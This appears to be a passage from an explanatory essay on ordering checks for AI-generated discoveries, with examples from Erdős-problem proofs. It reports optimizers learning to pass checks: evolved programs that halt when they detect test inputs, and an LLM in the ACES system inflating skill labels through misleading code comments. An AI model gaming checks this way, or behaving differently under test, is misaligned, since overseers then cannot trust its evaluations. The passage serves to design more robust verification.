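For example, suppose rescoring a program costs $10 and rejects half of all programs, while an expert's review costs $500 and rejects 80%. Checking a program costs $260 on average if rescoring comes first and $502 if the expert's review does.

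Researchers should usually run null solutions through the evaluator first, because this one test protects every later candidate. Score alarms, rescoring and perturbation tests often take little effort because a computer can run them. Ablation and reading the code take more of a person's time. Building a design usually comes last, although for a small circuit it may take fewer resources than a detailed simulation.

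In mathematics, a literature search should come early, because it can take only minutes and many results turn out to be known. Quanta Magazine reports that on Christmas morning in 2025, Kevin Barreto posted an AI proof for Erdős problem 333. He and Liam Price believed it was the first fully autonomous solution to an Erdős problem that no human had solved. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the problem himself in a 1977 paper. Barreto asked everyone on the website to put more effort into searching the literature, and said he had made the same mistake once before.

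About eleven days after that post, Barreto and Price had an AI solution to problem 728, and this time nobody could find an earlier one. The result counts as new, but Liu describes the problem as minor and says it was solved with known methods.

Running the easiest check first is a problem if it often rejects good results, because those results never reach the later checks. If the first check rejects 30% of genuine discoveries, even perfect later checks can't recover them. An early check should therefore rarely reject a result outright, and should pass doubtful cases to later checks.

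### Checks that the search learns to pass

A check is much less useful when the optimizer can adapt to it. Charles Ofria wanted to study how self-copying programs evolve to withstand harmful mutations, without gains in copying speed confusing the results, so he tested for mutants that copied themselves faster. The programs evolved to get past his test.

The first programs to get past the test stopped copying themselves when they received the test's inputs, which Lehman and colleagues compare to an animal playing dead in front of a predator. This required no understanding of the test, because any mutant that happened to stop at the right moment survived and passed the behavior to its descendants.

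Once Ofria varied the inputs, some programs passed by chance instead. One that performed a speed-increasing task half the time had a 50% chance of passing, and if it passed, it could copy itself faster in the normal environment.

Testing each mutant more times would have helped less than it seems. A program that performs the task half the time has only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing ten independent tests. But if 1,000 such mutants appear, there is a 62% chance that at least one passes. Its exact copies would then face no further test, because Ofria's system tested only new mutants.

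Ofria eventually solved the problem by comparing programs with their ancestors in the normal environment. This check was still part of the evolutionary process, but a program could no longer pass by behaving differently during a test, because Ofria measured its speed in the same environment where it had to copy itself faster to gain any advantage.

Language models can adapt to a check in a similar way. Dharna and colleagues describe ACES, a system for collecting programming puzzles that cover every combination of skills. One model writes the puzzles, and another labels the skills each one requires. In one experiment that began with three puzzles, the first model started adding comments that described its code as requiring advanced skills. The second model copied these descriptions into its labels, so the collection looked varied even though much of the code was simple and unrelated to the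 labels. The researchers fixed this by showing the second model only the code.

Asking for revisions until a reviewer approves has a similar effect, even if nobody intends it. Price gave each AI proof to a new copy of the chatbot to check, and repeated this until he had something that looked workable. Suppose such a reviewer approves a wrong proof 20% of the time, and its mistakes on successive versions are independent. After ten wrong versions, there is an 89% chance that it has approved at least one. Almost every correct proof would also have passed by then, so approval would multiply the odds that a proof is right by only about 1.1, compared with 4.75 for a single review.

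The reviews may still be worth doing, because they can help the chatbot improve a proof. But researchers then need a check that had no part in the revisions. Price says he doesn't know enough mathematics to verify the final proofs, so he and Barreto look for mathematicians willing to read them. For problem 728, Barreto also had Aristotle, an AI tool from the company Harmonic, certify that the argument was logically sound.
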